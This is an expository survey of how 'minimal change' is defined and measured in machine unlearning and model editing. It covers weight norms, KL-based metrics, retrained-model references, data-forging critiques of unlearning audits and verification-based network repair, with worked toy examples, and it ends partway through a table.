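# Minimal Change in Machine Unlearning and Model Editing: How It Is Defined, Measured and Compared

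## Unlearning, model editing and the aim of changing little

Machine unlearning removes particular training data, or the knowledge that came from it, from a trained machine learning model. Model editing, a closely related practice, rewrites a particular fact in a trained model. The obvious alternative to both is to correct the training data and train again, which can take several weeks and cost millions of dollars for a modern deep network, as Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues (2022) note in *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning*. Both unlearning and editing should also preserve everything else the model could do.

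A language model trained on a lot of biology can answer questions about culturing yeast, but also about making a virus more transmissible. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) tried to remove the dangerous knowledge and keep the rest. They further trained Zephyr-7B, an open chat model with 7 billion parameters, to change its internal activity on papers related to hazardous research while keeping that activity close to the original on ordinary Wikipedia text. Accuracy on four-choice questions about hazardous biology fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing would score 25%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam in academic subjects, fell from 58.5% to 57.0%.

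The MMLU average fell by only 1.5 points, but the virology score within it dropped steeply while the college biology score held up. Li and colleagues say that their method unlearns too much.

The unlearning and editing methods discussed here alter a model's weights. Each layer of a neural network multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights and passes the results on, usually through a simple function such as one that turns negative values into zero. The numbers passed between layers are called activations. Training sets the weights, which then determine the model's output for any input. The original model is the trained model before any of these changes, and θ₀ stands for its full list of weights.

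*Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) defines the forget set as the part of the training data whose influence should be removed, the retain set as the rest, and the retrained model as what the same training procedure would produce from the retain set alone. In practice, the terms are used more loosely. Li and colleagues used a set of papers as the forget set to represent a whole subject, not as a list of training examples to delete. They had also collected a biology-specific retain set, but they used general Wikipedia text instead because their method worked better when the forget and retain sets had little in common. As a result, nothing in the retain set indicated that knowledge of virology should be kept.

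*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes model editing, where the editor knows in advance what the model should believe afterwards, from unlearning, which removes something without necessarily replacing it. In a standard example of editing, from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), the goal is to make the model place Seattle's Space Needle in Paris without changing its other beliefs. Editors call leaving other beliefs unchanged locality, or specificity.

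### The common form of the problem

Most of this work fits, more or less exactly, one template:

minimise D(θ, θ_ref) over all weights θ that pass the removal constraint.

Here D is some distance, θ_ref is a reference model, and the removal constraint is the test a changed model must pass to count as having forgotten the target or adopted the edit. Refaeli and Katz (2021), in *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks*, give the version for repairing a network that misclassifies a known list of inputs. Their minimal modification problem is to find the smallest weight change δ, in some norm, such that the network with weights θ₀ + δ classifies every listed input correctly.

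The template does not specify the distance, the reference or the constraint. Calling a change "minimal" requires choosing all three, though papers sometimes leave these choices unstated. The reference is usually the original model, but formal definitions of unlearning use the retrained model instead.

The minimal modification is defined only once the removal constraint is fixed. When distance is measured from the original model, the original is at distance zero, so if it already meets the constraint, the minimal modification is to do nothing. For example, Zephyr scored 65.5% on hazardous biology before any modification, so it would already meet a constraint of "score no more than 70% on hazardous biology". A limit of 30% would require a different model, at some positive distance from the original.

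### Norms and KL divergence

If unlearning changes a model's four weights from (1.0, −0.5, 2.0, 0.2) to (1.3, −0.5, 1.6, 0.2), the difference is δ = (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0). There are four common ways to measure the size of δ.

| Measure | Rule | Value for δ |
|---|---|---|
| L0 count | number of entries that are not zero | 2 |
| L1 norm | sum of the absolute values | 0.7 |
| L2 norm | square root of the sum of squares | 0.5 |
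| L∞ norm | largest absolute value | 0.4 |

The L0 count is the number of weights that changed, regardless of how far each moved. (Strictly, it is not a norm, because doubling δ leaves it unchanged.) L∞ depends only on the weight that moved furthest. L1 and L2 lie between the two, and L2 gives more emphasis to large individual moves than L1 does.

All four compare weights. To compare behaviour, researchers mostly use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, between the probabilities that two models assign to the same set of outcomes:

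KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) ).

It is zero when P and Q agree and positive otherwise. Say that for some prompt the original model gives three possible next words the probabilities P = (0.50, 0.40, 0.10), and the changed model gives them Q = (0.50, 0.49, 0.01). The first word contributes nothing. The other two give

KL(P‖Q) = 0.40 · ln(0.40/0.49) + 0.10 · ln(0.10/0.01) ≈ −0.081 + 0.230 = 0.149

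KL(Q‖P) = 0.49 · ln(0.49/0.40) + 0.01 · ln(0.01/0.10) ≈ 0.099 − 0.023 = 0.076.

For the same pair of models, KL(P‖Q) is about twice KL(Q‖P). KL(P‖Q) weights each outcome by how often the original model produced it, so a word that has nearly vanished adds a lot to the sum. If the third word's probability had fallen to exactly zero, KL(P‖Q) would be infinite, while KL(Q‖P) would still be only about 0.11.

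Many unlearning methods add a KL penalty that keeps the changed model near the original on retained data, but the order of the two models in this penalty is not standard. *GRIP* (2026) puts the original model first, while *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) puts the changed model first. Retain KL, the average of KL(original‖changed) over retained data, follows the order in *GRIP*.

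### How the choices alter the answer

Refaeli and Katz work through a toy network small enough to check by hand. On the input 1 it outputs 11 for class 1 and −11 for class 2, and the repair must make class 2 win by a margin of 0.1. Changing a single last-layer weight from 1 to −1.21 achieves this, with an L1 distance of 2.21. They also find a repair that changes an early weight from 0.01 to 0 and a last-layer weight from −1 to 1.1, for a total L1 distance of 2.11. The two-weight repair is smaller by L1, L2 or L∞ but twice as large by L0, which counts the weights changed.

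Changing the constraint can also reverse the order of the repairs, even when the distance measure stays the same. If class 2 must win by a margin of 1 instead of 0.1, the one-weight repair on the same network works out to a distance of 2.3, and the repair through the same two weights to 3.01.

*Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Khalafi, Ribeiro and Ding, 2026) explicitly applies the template to unlearning in image generators. It minimises the KL divergence from the pretrained model and compares two removal constraints. The first requires the new model's output distribution to be at least a set KL divergence from the distribution of the unwanted concept. The second requires the new model's samples to have low average likelihood under that unwanted distribution. The paper illustrates the difference with a distribution that has three humps, one of which must be removed. The KL constraint also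 pushes the two remaining humps away from where the third one was, and the likelihood constraint does not. Both solutions minimise the same distance from the same pretrained model, but the one under the KL constraint visibly disturbs what it was supposed to keep.

For language models, the constraint is most often a score on questions about the forgotten material. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) argue in *SoK* for a stricter test, on the grounds that the quality of forgetting also depends on how easily the model relearns the material with minimal guidance, which a score taken straight after unlearning does not measure. Fewer models pass a stricter test, so the minimal distance either stays the same or increases.

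In practice, few unlearning methods for language models impose a constraint. Most minimise a weighted sum, the forget loss plus λ times the retain loss, where the researcher chooses λ to set how much preserving retained behaviour counts relative to forgetting. Khalafi and colleagues prove that, if one could choose freely among all probability distributions, suitable weights would recover the constrained optimum exactly, though these weights are hard to find. In their experiments on removing concepts from a text-to-image model, equal weights gave the same degree of unlearning as the constrained method but moved the model further from the pretrained one. A weighted sum also doesn't fix the amount of forgetting in advance, so two methods, each run at its developers' preferred λ, have usually met different removal constraints, and their distances from the original model are not directly comparable.

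### The main families of methods

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make the text in the forget set less probable. *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that researchers commonly pair it with normal training on the retain set. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats the forget examples as answers to avoid and lowers their probability relative to the original model. Its loss is bounded, unlike that of plain gradient ascent. Neither method is built to protect retained behaviour, so researchers add the retain loss or the KL penalty.

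Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), as described in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026), pushes the activations at one chosen layer towards a random direction on forget-set text and penalises any change in the activations on retain-set text. The Zephyr experiment used an early form called CUT, which took its direction from the difference between the prompts "you are a novice" and "you are an expert" in the hazardous topic. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) treats CUT and RMU as the same method.

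Pruning switches off individual weights or neurons, such as those whose activations differ most between forget and retain data. Locate-then-edit methods find the layer and word position at which a model retrieves a fact, then calculate a change to that layer's weight matrix. ROME, the version by Meng and colleagues, follows the same template. It changes one matrix so as to minimize the least-squares change in the matrix's responses to other inputs, subject to an equality constraint that makes the edited subject return the new fact.

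The families of methods limit different kinds of change. A KL penalty limits the shift in outputs, RMU limits the shift in activations at one layer, pruning tends to limit the number of parts of the model changed, and ROME limits the disturbance to the associations stored in one matrix.

### The benchmarks

Most of the evidence comes from four datasets. TOFU, by Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), consists of 200 invented authors with 20 question-and-answer pairs each. A model is fine-tuned on all 200 authors and must then forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. WMDP, the source of the hazardous-biology questions, contains multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Li and colleagues report 4,157 questions, while *Exploration Hacking* reports 3,668. CounterFact has 21,919 requests to write a false fact into a model. According to *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in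 Mamba* (2024), these come with paraphrases, which test whether the edit generalises, and "neighbourhood" prompts, which test whether it has affected other facts. ZsRE (zero-shot relation extraction) is a question-answering dataset that editing researchers adapted. In the 10,000 records Meng and colleagues used, each fact comes with a paraphrase and one unrelated fact.

TOFU has an advantage over the others because the authors it describes are fictitious. A model could have learned about them only through fine-tuning, so Maini and colleagues can train a comparison model that never saw the forget set.

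### Why anyone wants a small change

The usual reason for keeping changes small is to limit side effects. Refaeli and Katz assume that the network they are repairing is mostly correct, and argue that a smaller change to its weights will preserve more of its behaviour on other inputs. This heuristic is plausible but can fail. *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization* (2021) objects that minimal deviation in the weights does not guarantee preserved performance, and gives a network in which moving one weight from 0.01 to 0.02 fixes the faulty point but may substantially shift the network's behaviour. A small change also has a large effect in Refaeli and Katz's own example. One of the two changes in their smaller repair, from 0.01 to 0, reduces an activation in the third hidden layer from 10 to 0, because later weights magnify its effect.

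Another reason to change little is to save computing resources. Li and colleagues updated only three layers, which saved enough memory to run their method on a model with 34 billion parameters. But finding the smallest change can take a lot of computation. Refaeli and Katz's tool searches an infinite space of candidates, calls a verification program repeatedly, and returns the best repair it has found when time runs out. Commercially, the saving that matters is over retraining, and a method can achieve it without minimising the change.

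Auditing provides the weakest argument for minimal change, although a model that has changed little does seem easier to inspect. Mercuri and colleagues propose a "certificate of unlearning" that auditors could recompute for themselves. They define it by how little information about the forget set remains in the model, not by the model's distance from the original. Under their definition, retraining from scratch has the simplest certificate, even though it can change every weight in the network.

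## What the change is measured against

Distance from the original model matters most to anyone who wants the system to keep working as before, while distance from the retrained model matters most to anyone who wants the data gone. A third reference is an ideal model that differs from the original only in the knowledge the change was meant to remove or rewrite. Nobody has a general procedure for producing this model, but people often have it in mind when they object to side effects. When Li and colleagues objected to the loss of virology knowledge, they were in effect comparing their result with a model that had lost only the hazardous part of that knowledge.

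A model with two weights is enough to show how the three references can differ. It predicts the price of a house, in hundreds of thousands of dollars, as w₁ for a house without a garden and w₁ + w₂ for a house with one. In the training data, house A has no garden and sold for 1, and house B has a garden and sold for 3. Only the weights (1, 2) fit both sales. The owner of B then asks for that sale to be forgotten. Retraining without it never moves w₂ from its starting value, because the remaining house has no garden. If w₂ starts at zero, the retrained model is (1, 0).

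Say that a changed model is acceptable if it still prices A correctly and misses the price of B by at least 1.

| Model | Weights | Price for B | L2 distance from original | L2 distance from retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 2) | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Acceptable, lower price | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Acceptable, higher price | (1, 3) | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Retrained | (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Ideal | (1, 0.5) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

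Two acceptable models tie for nearest to the original, and one of them lies in the opposite direction from the retrained model. If distance is measured from the retrained model instead, the nearest acceptable model is the retrained model itself, which is twice as far from the original as either of the other two.

The ideal model is different again, because the owner wanted it to forget one sale but still reflect the fact that gardens add value. If gardens in the area typically add $50,000, the ideal weights are (1, 0.5). The retain set doesn't contain that figure, so someone has to supply it from outside. This makes the ideal model awkward to measure against, even though it is arguably what most people want.

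### Why there is no single retrained model

Real training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order. If w₂ starts at a random value with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, retraining on house A leaves that value unchanged. One run might end at (1, 0.07) and the next at (1, −0.12). Both are retrained models, so the standard definition of unlearning compares the distribution of models that unlearning can produce with the distribution that retraining can produce.

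Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, give the usual form, which they take from earlier work by Neel and colleagues. Write T(D) for the model that the training algorithm T returns on the dataset D, F for the forget set, and U for the unlearning algorithm. U achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every forget set F and every set S of possible models,

Pr[U(T(D), F) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[T(D∖F) ∈ S] + δ

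Pr[T(D∖F) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(T(D), F) ∈ S] + δ.

Here ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ allows a small additional difference. For example, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, if 20% of retrained models would complete a given sentence with a particular name, then between about 17% and 23% of unlearned models must do so. Setting both to zero gives exact unlearning, where the two distributions are identical. The form comes from differential privacy, a standard for limiting what a published result reveals about any one person in the data.

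A method can fail this definition even if it always returns the centre of the retrained distribution, which is (1, 0) for the house model. If S contains only that point, the method's output is in S with probability 1, but the result of retraining from a random start is in S with probability 0. The method therefore fails for any δ below 1. This is one reason methods with formal guarantees add random noise to the weights.

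For large neural networks, the definition is mostly an unmet goal. Georgiev and colleagues note that algorithms meeting it exist for convex models, whose loss has a single valley, and for some networks when the training process is altered. In other cases, they think fully satisfying it is probably impossible. Checking it would also mean comparing distributions over millions or billions of weights, so researchers use measures that are easier to compute.

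### Verification error

The simplest substitute is to retrain once and measure the L2 distance between the unlearned weights and the retrained weights. Thudi, Deza and colleagues (2021) call this distance the verification error in *Unrolling SGD*. The last column of the table gives it for the house example.

They prefer verification error to other measures because a small value implies other kinds of closeness. If the weights converge, so do the outputs on any finite set of inputs. Under some assumptions about the noise in training and the form of the unlearning update, the average verification error also bounds the gap between the two distributions of weights. The converse fails because reordering a network's neurons can change the weights a lot without changing any output.

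To compute the verification error one needs the retrained model, and whoever has that has no need of the unlearned one. Thudi and colleagues also point out that repeating the same training run, with the same starting weights and data order, can end at different weights because of rounding in the hardware. They therefore derive a substitute that needs no retraining:

e = η² · (‖w_t − w_init‖₂ / t) · σ · (t² − t)/2,

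where η is the learning rate, t is the number of training steps, σ is an average measure of how sharply the loss curves, and w_init and w_t are the weights before and after training. It estimates the error left by one particular cheap method, which adds back the gradient of the forgotten example computed at w_init. The length in the formula is how far the weights moved during the original training, not during unlearning. A model that moved less in training should be easier to unlearn from.

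A small verification error is also a poor indicator of privacy. The same paper applied an existing unlearning method to image classifiers under 27 training settings and compared the verification error with a membership inference score, which estimates how confidently an attacker could tell that the example was in the training data. The correlation was −0.29 on one dataset and −0.02 on the other.

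### Different quantities under the name KL

KL divergence compares two probability distributions, and unlearning papers apply it to very different kinds. Retain KL, defined earlier, compares two models' probabilities for the next word. Other researchers use KL divergence to compare distributions of weights across training runs, where each outcome is a whole model rather than a word.

*Second-Order Information Matters* (Gu, Sultana and colleagues, 2024) explains the advantage of comparing models by their weights. Anything an attacker computes from a model is a function of its weights, and applying the same function to two distributions can't increase the KL divergence between them. A small KL divergence between the distributions of unlearned and retrained weights therefore limits every possible attack. However, estimating the distribution of retrained weights requires retraining many times.

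KL divergence of margins (KLoM) still uses repeated training runs but compares only the models' outputs. For each input, the margin measures how strongly a classifier favours the correct class over the others. KLoM is the KL divergence from the margins of many retrained models to those of many unlearned models, and zero means perfect unlearning on that input. Georgiev and colleagues, who define the metric, estimate it with 100 models of each kind and sort the margins into 20 bins, which caps the score at about 12. They report averages and 95th percentiles for the forget set, the retain set and held-out data, to detect damage in any of them.

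The house model illustrates the difference, with predicted prices in place of margins. Suppose one method returns (1, 1) and another returns (1, 3), each with random noise of standard deviation 0.1 on w₂, the same spread as retraining gives. For two bell curves of equal spread, KL is the squared difference of their means divided by twice the variance. For house B, the KL is 1/0.02 = 50 for the first method and 9/0.02 = 450 for the second, although both are equally far from the original model. For house A, it is zero for both methods. The KL between the distributions of weights is also 50 and 450, but it is a single number for the whole model, so it does not show that the predictions for A are unaffected.

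KLoM also detects a failure that U-LiRA, a leading earlier test, misses. In U-LiRA, an attacker looks at a model's output on an example and guesses whether the example came from the forget set or from data the model never saw. A model that answers at random passes U-LiRA because it treats both kinds of example alike, but it scores badly on KLoM because retrained models don't answer at random.

The figures that Gu and colleagues report for GPT-Neo 125M, a small language model, belong to neither of these types. They compared the model's last layer after unlearning with its last layer after retraining. The KL was 1,176,792 for gradient ascent, 4,174 for Fisher Forgetting and 425 for Fisher Removal. The last two are their methods that use the curvature of the loss. The accompanying plots are histograms of the individual weight values in that layer, and the KL figures appear to come from these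 rather than from repeated training runs, although Gu and colleagues present them as the KL between distributions of models.

| Quantity | What the probabilities are spread over | What supplies them |
|---|---|---|
| Retain KL | possible next words | one original and one changed model |
| KL between weight distributions | possible models | many training runs on each side |
| KLoM | possible margins on one input | many training runs on each side |
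| KL in the GPT-Neo comparison | values of individual weights | apparently one layer from each of two models |

A histogram of weight values records how many weights have each value, but not which weights have it. Changing the weights from (1, 2) to (2, 1) would leave the histogram unchanged, although the house model would then price house A at 2. The largest figure, a KL above a million, is also odd. For ordinary probabilities, it would require some outcome to be more than e^1,000,000 times as likely under one distribution as under the other, a ratio far too large for standard computer arithmetic to represent. The calculation most likely used raw counts of weights instead of probabilities, in which case the figures also depend on the size of the layer.

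The ranking may still be informative, since gradient ascent spread the weights much further than the Fisher methods did, but it is a weak guide to forgetting. In a separate test on medical transcripts with the same model, gradient ascent and Fisher Forgetting each reduced the number of memorised samples from 16 to 8, although their KL figures differ by a factor of about 280. Fisher Removal left 4 memorised samples and retraining left none.

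### Whether closeness can prove that data is gone

All of these measures assume that a model close to a retrained one has unlearned. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that having close weights does not prove this. Suppose a third house, C, also had a garden and sold for 3. Retraining without B would then give (1, 2), the same weights as the original model. The model's owner could leave it unchanged and truthfully say that it has the same weights as a model trained without B.

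The argument also works without exact duplicates. Standard training moves the weights by the average gradient over a small batch of examples, and quite different batches can have nearly the same average. A model owner who kept a log of the training run can find each step that used the unwanted example, search for a batch without it that produces almost the same step, and write that batch into the log instead. The forged log describes a plausible training run that never used the example and ends at the original weights, so the same weights count as both unlearned and not unlearned.

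Thudi and colleagues prove that for any error tolerance above zero, almost every finite dataset is part of a larger finite one that can be forged from entirely different examples. Large batches make this easier, because averages over many examples cluster around the same mean. They also tested forging on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, drawing random batches that left out the chosen example and keeping the batch whose step came closest to the real step. With batches of 1,000, the error per step was around 10⁻⁶.

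Later work disputes how well this would survive an audit. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) found that existing attacks leave errors often several orders of magnitude larger than those from honestly rerunning the same computation, so an auditor with the log could detect the forgery. It also calls for research into stronger attacks. In *The Measure of Deception*, Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) bound the volume of possible data that could serve as a forgery by a multiple of ε^((d−r)/2), where ε is here the tolerated error in the gradient, d is the number of dimensions of a data point and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. If d − r is 10, making the tolerance ten times stricter shrinks the bound by a factor of 100,000. A forger would need very unusual data, which statistical tests on the claimed batches might reveal.

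These replies suggest that forging is a poor way to deceive an auditor who can inspect the training log. They don't justify the inference from weights alone, because there is nothing unusual to detect in the example with house C, and someone who sees only the final weights has no log to test.

The (ε, δ) definition partly avoids the problem because it fixes the training algorithm, including how it picks its batches. That algorithm could pick the same batches as someone choosing them by hand, but this is typically very unlikely. However, the guarantee applies to the procedure, and nobody can tell from a finished model alone which procedure produced it. Thudi and colleagues likewise conclude that an owner can only usefully claim to have run a particular algorithm, and must let others check the claim. *zkUnlearner* (2025) makes this check possible with cryptographic proofs of the unlearning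 computation, and adds defences against two known forging attacks. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) replaces comparison with a retrained model with a test of statistical independence that an auditor can run on outputs. It proves that passing this test, together with a limit on lost performance, implies approximate unlearning in the older sense.

### When the original model already fits the retain set

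Some definitions avoid retraining by describing the target mathematically, as a model that minimises the loss on the retain set. This works if there is only one such model. Modern networks usually have far more weights than they need to fit their data, so many different settings of the weights fit it equally well. Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025), in *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization*, point out that the original model then meets the definition without any change, because a model that fits all the training data also fits the retain set. In the house example, every model of the form (1, w₂) prices A perfectly, including the original (1, 2), which still encodes the price of B.

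They therefore add a second criterion. Among all the models that minimise the loss on the retain set, the target is the one with the lowest complexity R:

minimise R(θ) over all θ that minimise the loss on the retain set.

R might be the L2 norm of the weights or the width of the network. With the L2 norm, the target for the house model is (1, 0), because any nonzero w₂ increases the norm without improving the fit. If R has a single minimiser, the target depends only on the retain set and so contains no information about the forget set. Simple models that fit their data also tend to generalise well. "Minimal" here describes the finished model, not the change. The weights (1, 0) have the smallest norm of any acceptable weights, but they are also the largest move from the original in the table.

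Theorem 2.1 in the paper applies to methods, including gradient ascent, that update the original weights by some combination of the loss gradient on the retain set, the loss gradient on the forget set and random noise with mean zero. If the original model fits every training example exactly, and an exact fit minimises the loss on each example, then any such method returns the original weights plus the noise, because both gradients are zero. The house model has zero error on both A and B, so gradient ascent on B does not change its weights.

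The theorem's conditions rarely hold exactly for language models. These models seldom fit all their training text exactly, and their training loss keeps falling slightly as they become more confident, so the gradients are seldom exactly zero. The theorem also covers only a single update from the original weights. It explains why gradient methods can stall on heavily overfitted models, but it doesn't show that they have no effect in practice.

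Block and colleagues use the gradient of the model's predictions instead, which does not vanish. They require the change δ to be at right angles to that gradient for every retained example, which keeps the retained predictions the same to a first approximation. Among such changes, they choose the δ that makes R(θ₀ + δ) small. For house A, the gradient of the prediction is (1, 0), so only w₂ can change. Minimising the L2 norm takes w₂ from 2 to 0, which is its value in the retrained model.

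In larger networks the approximation holds only near the original weights, so the method adds a penalty on the size of δ. This penalty pulls the solution back towards the original model. In the house model, minimising the squared norm of the weights plus the squared norm of the change gives w₂ = 1, halfway between its values in the original and retrained models.

### How much the forget set stands for

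Even when researchers agree to use a retrained model as the reference, they still have to choose what to leave out of its training data. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) separates two goals that usually share one name. Untraining removes the influence of the particular examples in the forget set, so its reference is a model trained on everything else. Unlearning, in the paper's narrower sense, removes the whole concept or behaviour that those examples represent, so its reference is a model trained without any example of it, including examples outside the forget set.

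Their example is a shape classifier whose forget set holds one star and two circles. After perfect untraining, the model still recognises the two circles because it can learn about circles from the many that remain, but it no longer recognises the star because few other stars are left. After unlearning, it recognises neither circles nor stars.

The gap between the goals depends on how far the model memorised the forget set. The paper uses a standard memorisation score, which is the probability that a model trained with an example predicts its label, minus the probability that a model trained without it does. A photograph of a cat mislabelled as a chair scores high, because no model would predict "chair" without having seen that example. An ordinary photograph of a cat scores near zero. If every example in the forget set scores near zero and has little influence on other predictions, the minimal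 change is zero for untraining but may be large for unlearning the concept, even with the same distance measure.

A higher loss on the forget set is therefore not always progress. In a plain-language account of their work, Georgiev, Park and colleagues use the *Harry Potter* books as an example. Some sentences in the books are so ordinary that a model trained without them would predict them anyway. Others should become harder to predict, but only as hard as they would be for a retrained model. Nobody knows that level without retraining, and different examples reach it at different times during unlearning, so stopping at any one point will overshoot on some and undershoot on others. The removal constraint in the house example has the same fault, because if house C is in the retain set, the retrained model prices B correctly and fails the constraint.

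A method built for one goal can work badly for the other. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments on corrupted training data in which methods that worked when given every corrupted example failed catastrophically when given only some of them. Tests designed for one goal can also be poor tests of the other. If a membership inference attack on the forget set fails completely, that is good evidence of untraining, but the model may still know the subject from other sources.

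Removing hazardous knowledge from Zephyr is an attempt at unlearning in this narrower sense, because the forget set only represented the subject to be forgotten. The proper reference would be a model trained without any text on that subject, but nobody can list all of that text. The paper acknowledges this difficulty, and also that very general abilities, such as detecting edges in images, may have no natural set of examples to leave out.

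### Edits that ought to have consequences

Model editing raises the same question about scope. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should do so however the question is worded, and Triantafillou and colleagues compare this with unlearning a concept from a few examples. They suggest comparing an edited model with one that had learned the desired fact from the start. That model would presumably differ from the original in more than one answer.

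RippleEdits, a 2023 benchmark by Cohen and colleagues, tests for these further differences. If an edit makes Jack Depp the son of Johnny Depp, the model should also treat him as a sibling of Lily-Rose Depp. Cohen and colleagues found that the editing methods they tested did not consistently change such related facts, and that stating the new fact in the prompt worked better.

The Space Needle edit illustrates the problem with calling an edit the smallest possible change when it changes a fact but not its consequences. The three original answers are that the Space Needle is in Seattle, that it is in the United States, and that Paris is in France.

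| Edit | Needle's city | Needle's country | Paris's country | Answers changed | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City only | Paris | United States | France | 1 | no |
| City and country | Paris | France | France | 2 | yes |
| City, and Paris moved | Paris | United States | United States | 2 | yes |

If the removal constraint covers only the first question, the city-only edit is minimal, even though it leaves the answers inconsistent. If the constraint also requires consistent answers, that edit fails, and the smallest acceptable change is two answers. Compared with an ideal model that places the Needle in France, the city-only edit changes one answer too few.

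Requiring consistency still leaves the other two edits tied. Most people would reject moving Paris to the United States, and a longer list of questions would show why, since the Louvre and the Eiffel Tower would also have to change country. The smallest consistent edit therefore depends on which other facts the comparison includes.

It is sometimes unclear what else should change after an edit. The Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair in Seattle. If an edit places it in Paris, perhaps the fair was held there, or the tower was moved. This is the problem philosophers call belief revision, which is how to accept a new belief while giving up as little as possible of the old ones. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase et al., 2024) argues that model editing faces the same unsolved problem. It proposes testing edits against an idealised Bayesian reasoner, which updates its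 probabilities for related facts by fixed rules, so that every edit in the test has a correct set of consequences.

Full consistency may also be too much to require, because a language model's answers can contradict each other before anyone edits it. A fairer requirement is that the edit add no new contradictions. Locality scores can also favor the worse edit if the list of answers that should stay the same includes the Needle's country. The better edit then loses a point for changing the country, while the inconsistent edit gets a full score.

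## Distance between weights

Measuring a change by how far the weights move avoids having to list the answers that should stay the same. *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification* (Goldberger, Adi and colleagues, 2020) formalized this idea, and Refaeli and Katz later extended that formal version. The problem takes a network N, a finite set X of inputs, and a condition Q on the labels that the network gives those inputs. A modified network N′ must have the same layers and neurons as N, so that every weight in one has a counterpart in the other. The distance between N and N′ is a norm of the difference between their weights.

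The modification problem is to decide whether some N′ within a distance δ satisfies Q. The minimal modification problem is to find the N′ that satisfies Q at the smallest distance.

The removal constraint Q covers only the inputs in X. For every other input, the method relies on the heuristic that a small weight change has small side effects.

### Solving the problem one layer at a time

A solver that can determine whether a suitable network exists within any given distance δ can also find the minimum distance by binary search. If a suitable network exists within a distance of 1 but not within 0.5, the minimum lies between 0.5 and 1, and repeatedly halving that interval narrows it to any tolerance.

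The yes-or-no question is hard because changes in different layers multiply each other. The networks here also apply ReLU, which turns negative values into zero, after each hidden layer, and this adds a change of slope for every neuron. Goldberger and colleagues therefore allow changes in only one layer. For a fixed input, the values entering that layer are known, so the only unknowns are the changes to its weights. They build a new network that takes these changes as its input and returns the modified network's output. Existing tools for neural network verification can then check whether any changes between −δ and δ give an acceptable output.

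If X contains several inputs, they make one copy of the new network for each, with all copies sharing the same unknowns. The computation needed grows quickly, because verification is NP-complete and known methods can take exponentially longer as the network gets larger. Changing only the output layer takes much less computation. No ReLU follows it, so under L∞ the task becomes a linear program, which solvers can handle at large scale.

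### A network with eight weights

Their running example has two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂), h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)

y₁ = h₁ − h₂, y₂ = −h₁ + h₂.

The input (3, 4) gives hidden values (0, 2) and output (−2, 2), so the network chooses label 2. The task is to make the first output at least as large as the second by changing only the output layer. Because h₁ is zero here, the weights leaving the first hidden unit make no difference. Let w₃ and w₄ be the changes to the weights leaving the second hidden unit. The outputs become 2(−1 + w₃) and 2(1 + w₄), so the requirement is

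w₃ − w₄ ≥ 2.

| Change (w₃, w₄) | Weights changed | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 2 | 2 | 1.41 | 1 |
| (1.5, −0.5) | 2 | 2 | 1.58 | 1.5 |
| (2, 0) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

L2 and L∞ are smallest for (1, −1), which has an L2 length of √2. The number of changed weights is smallest when a single weight moves by 2. L1 is the same for all three, since splitting the 2 between the weights doesn't change the total.

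Under L∞, once w₃ and w₄ have each moved by 1, the other two output weights can also move by up to 1 without increasing the distance. These extra changes don't affect the output for (3, 4), but they do affect the output for inputs that activate the first hidden unit.

All three repairs in the table are aimed at one input but have a large side effect. Each one makes y₁ − y₂ equal to 2h₁, which is never negative, so the repaired network cannot score label 2 above label 1 on any input. The original network, by contrast, never scored label 1 above label 2 on positive inputs.

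A smaller repair changes a weight in the first layer. The weight connecting the second input to the second hidden unit goes from −1 to −1.5, which makes h₂ zero at (3, 4) and gives the tie that the requirement allows. This change has size 0.5 by L1, L2 and L∞. It is also more local, because the input (3, 1) keeps its label of 2, whereas every repair in the table switches it to label 1. Searching only the output layer is faster but rules out this repair.

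### Removing watermarks from a digit classifier

Goldberger and colleagues tested their method on watermarks, which are secret inputs that a network's owner trains it to label in an unexpected way, to prove ownership later. Removing a watermark makes the network forget something it memorised, so the experiment is close to small-scale unlearning.

Their network recognised handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image dataset. It had 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 150 units and 10 outputs, and they trained it on 100 watermarks. For each watermark, they found the smallest change to the 1,500 output-layer weights that would make the network label it differently.

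| Change that removes one watermark | Average size | Average accuracy on digits | Range of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Smallest by L∞ | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.86 to 0.88 |
| Smallest by L1 | 27.95 | 0.94 | 0.56 to 0.97 |

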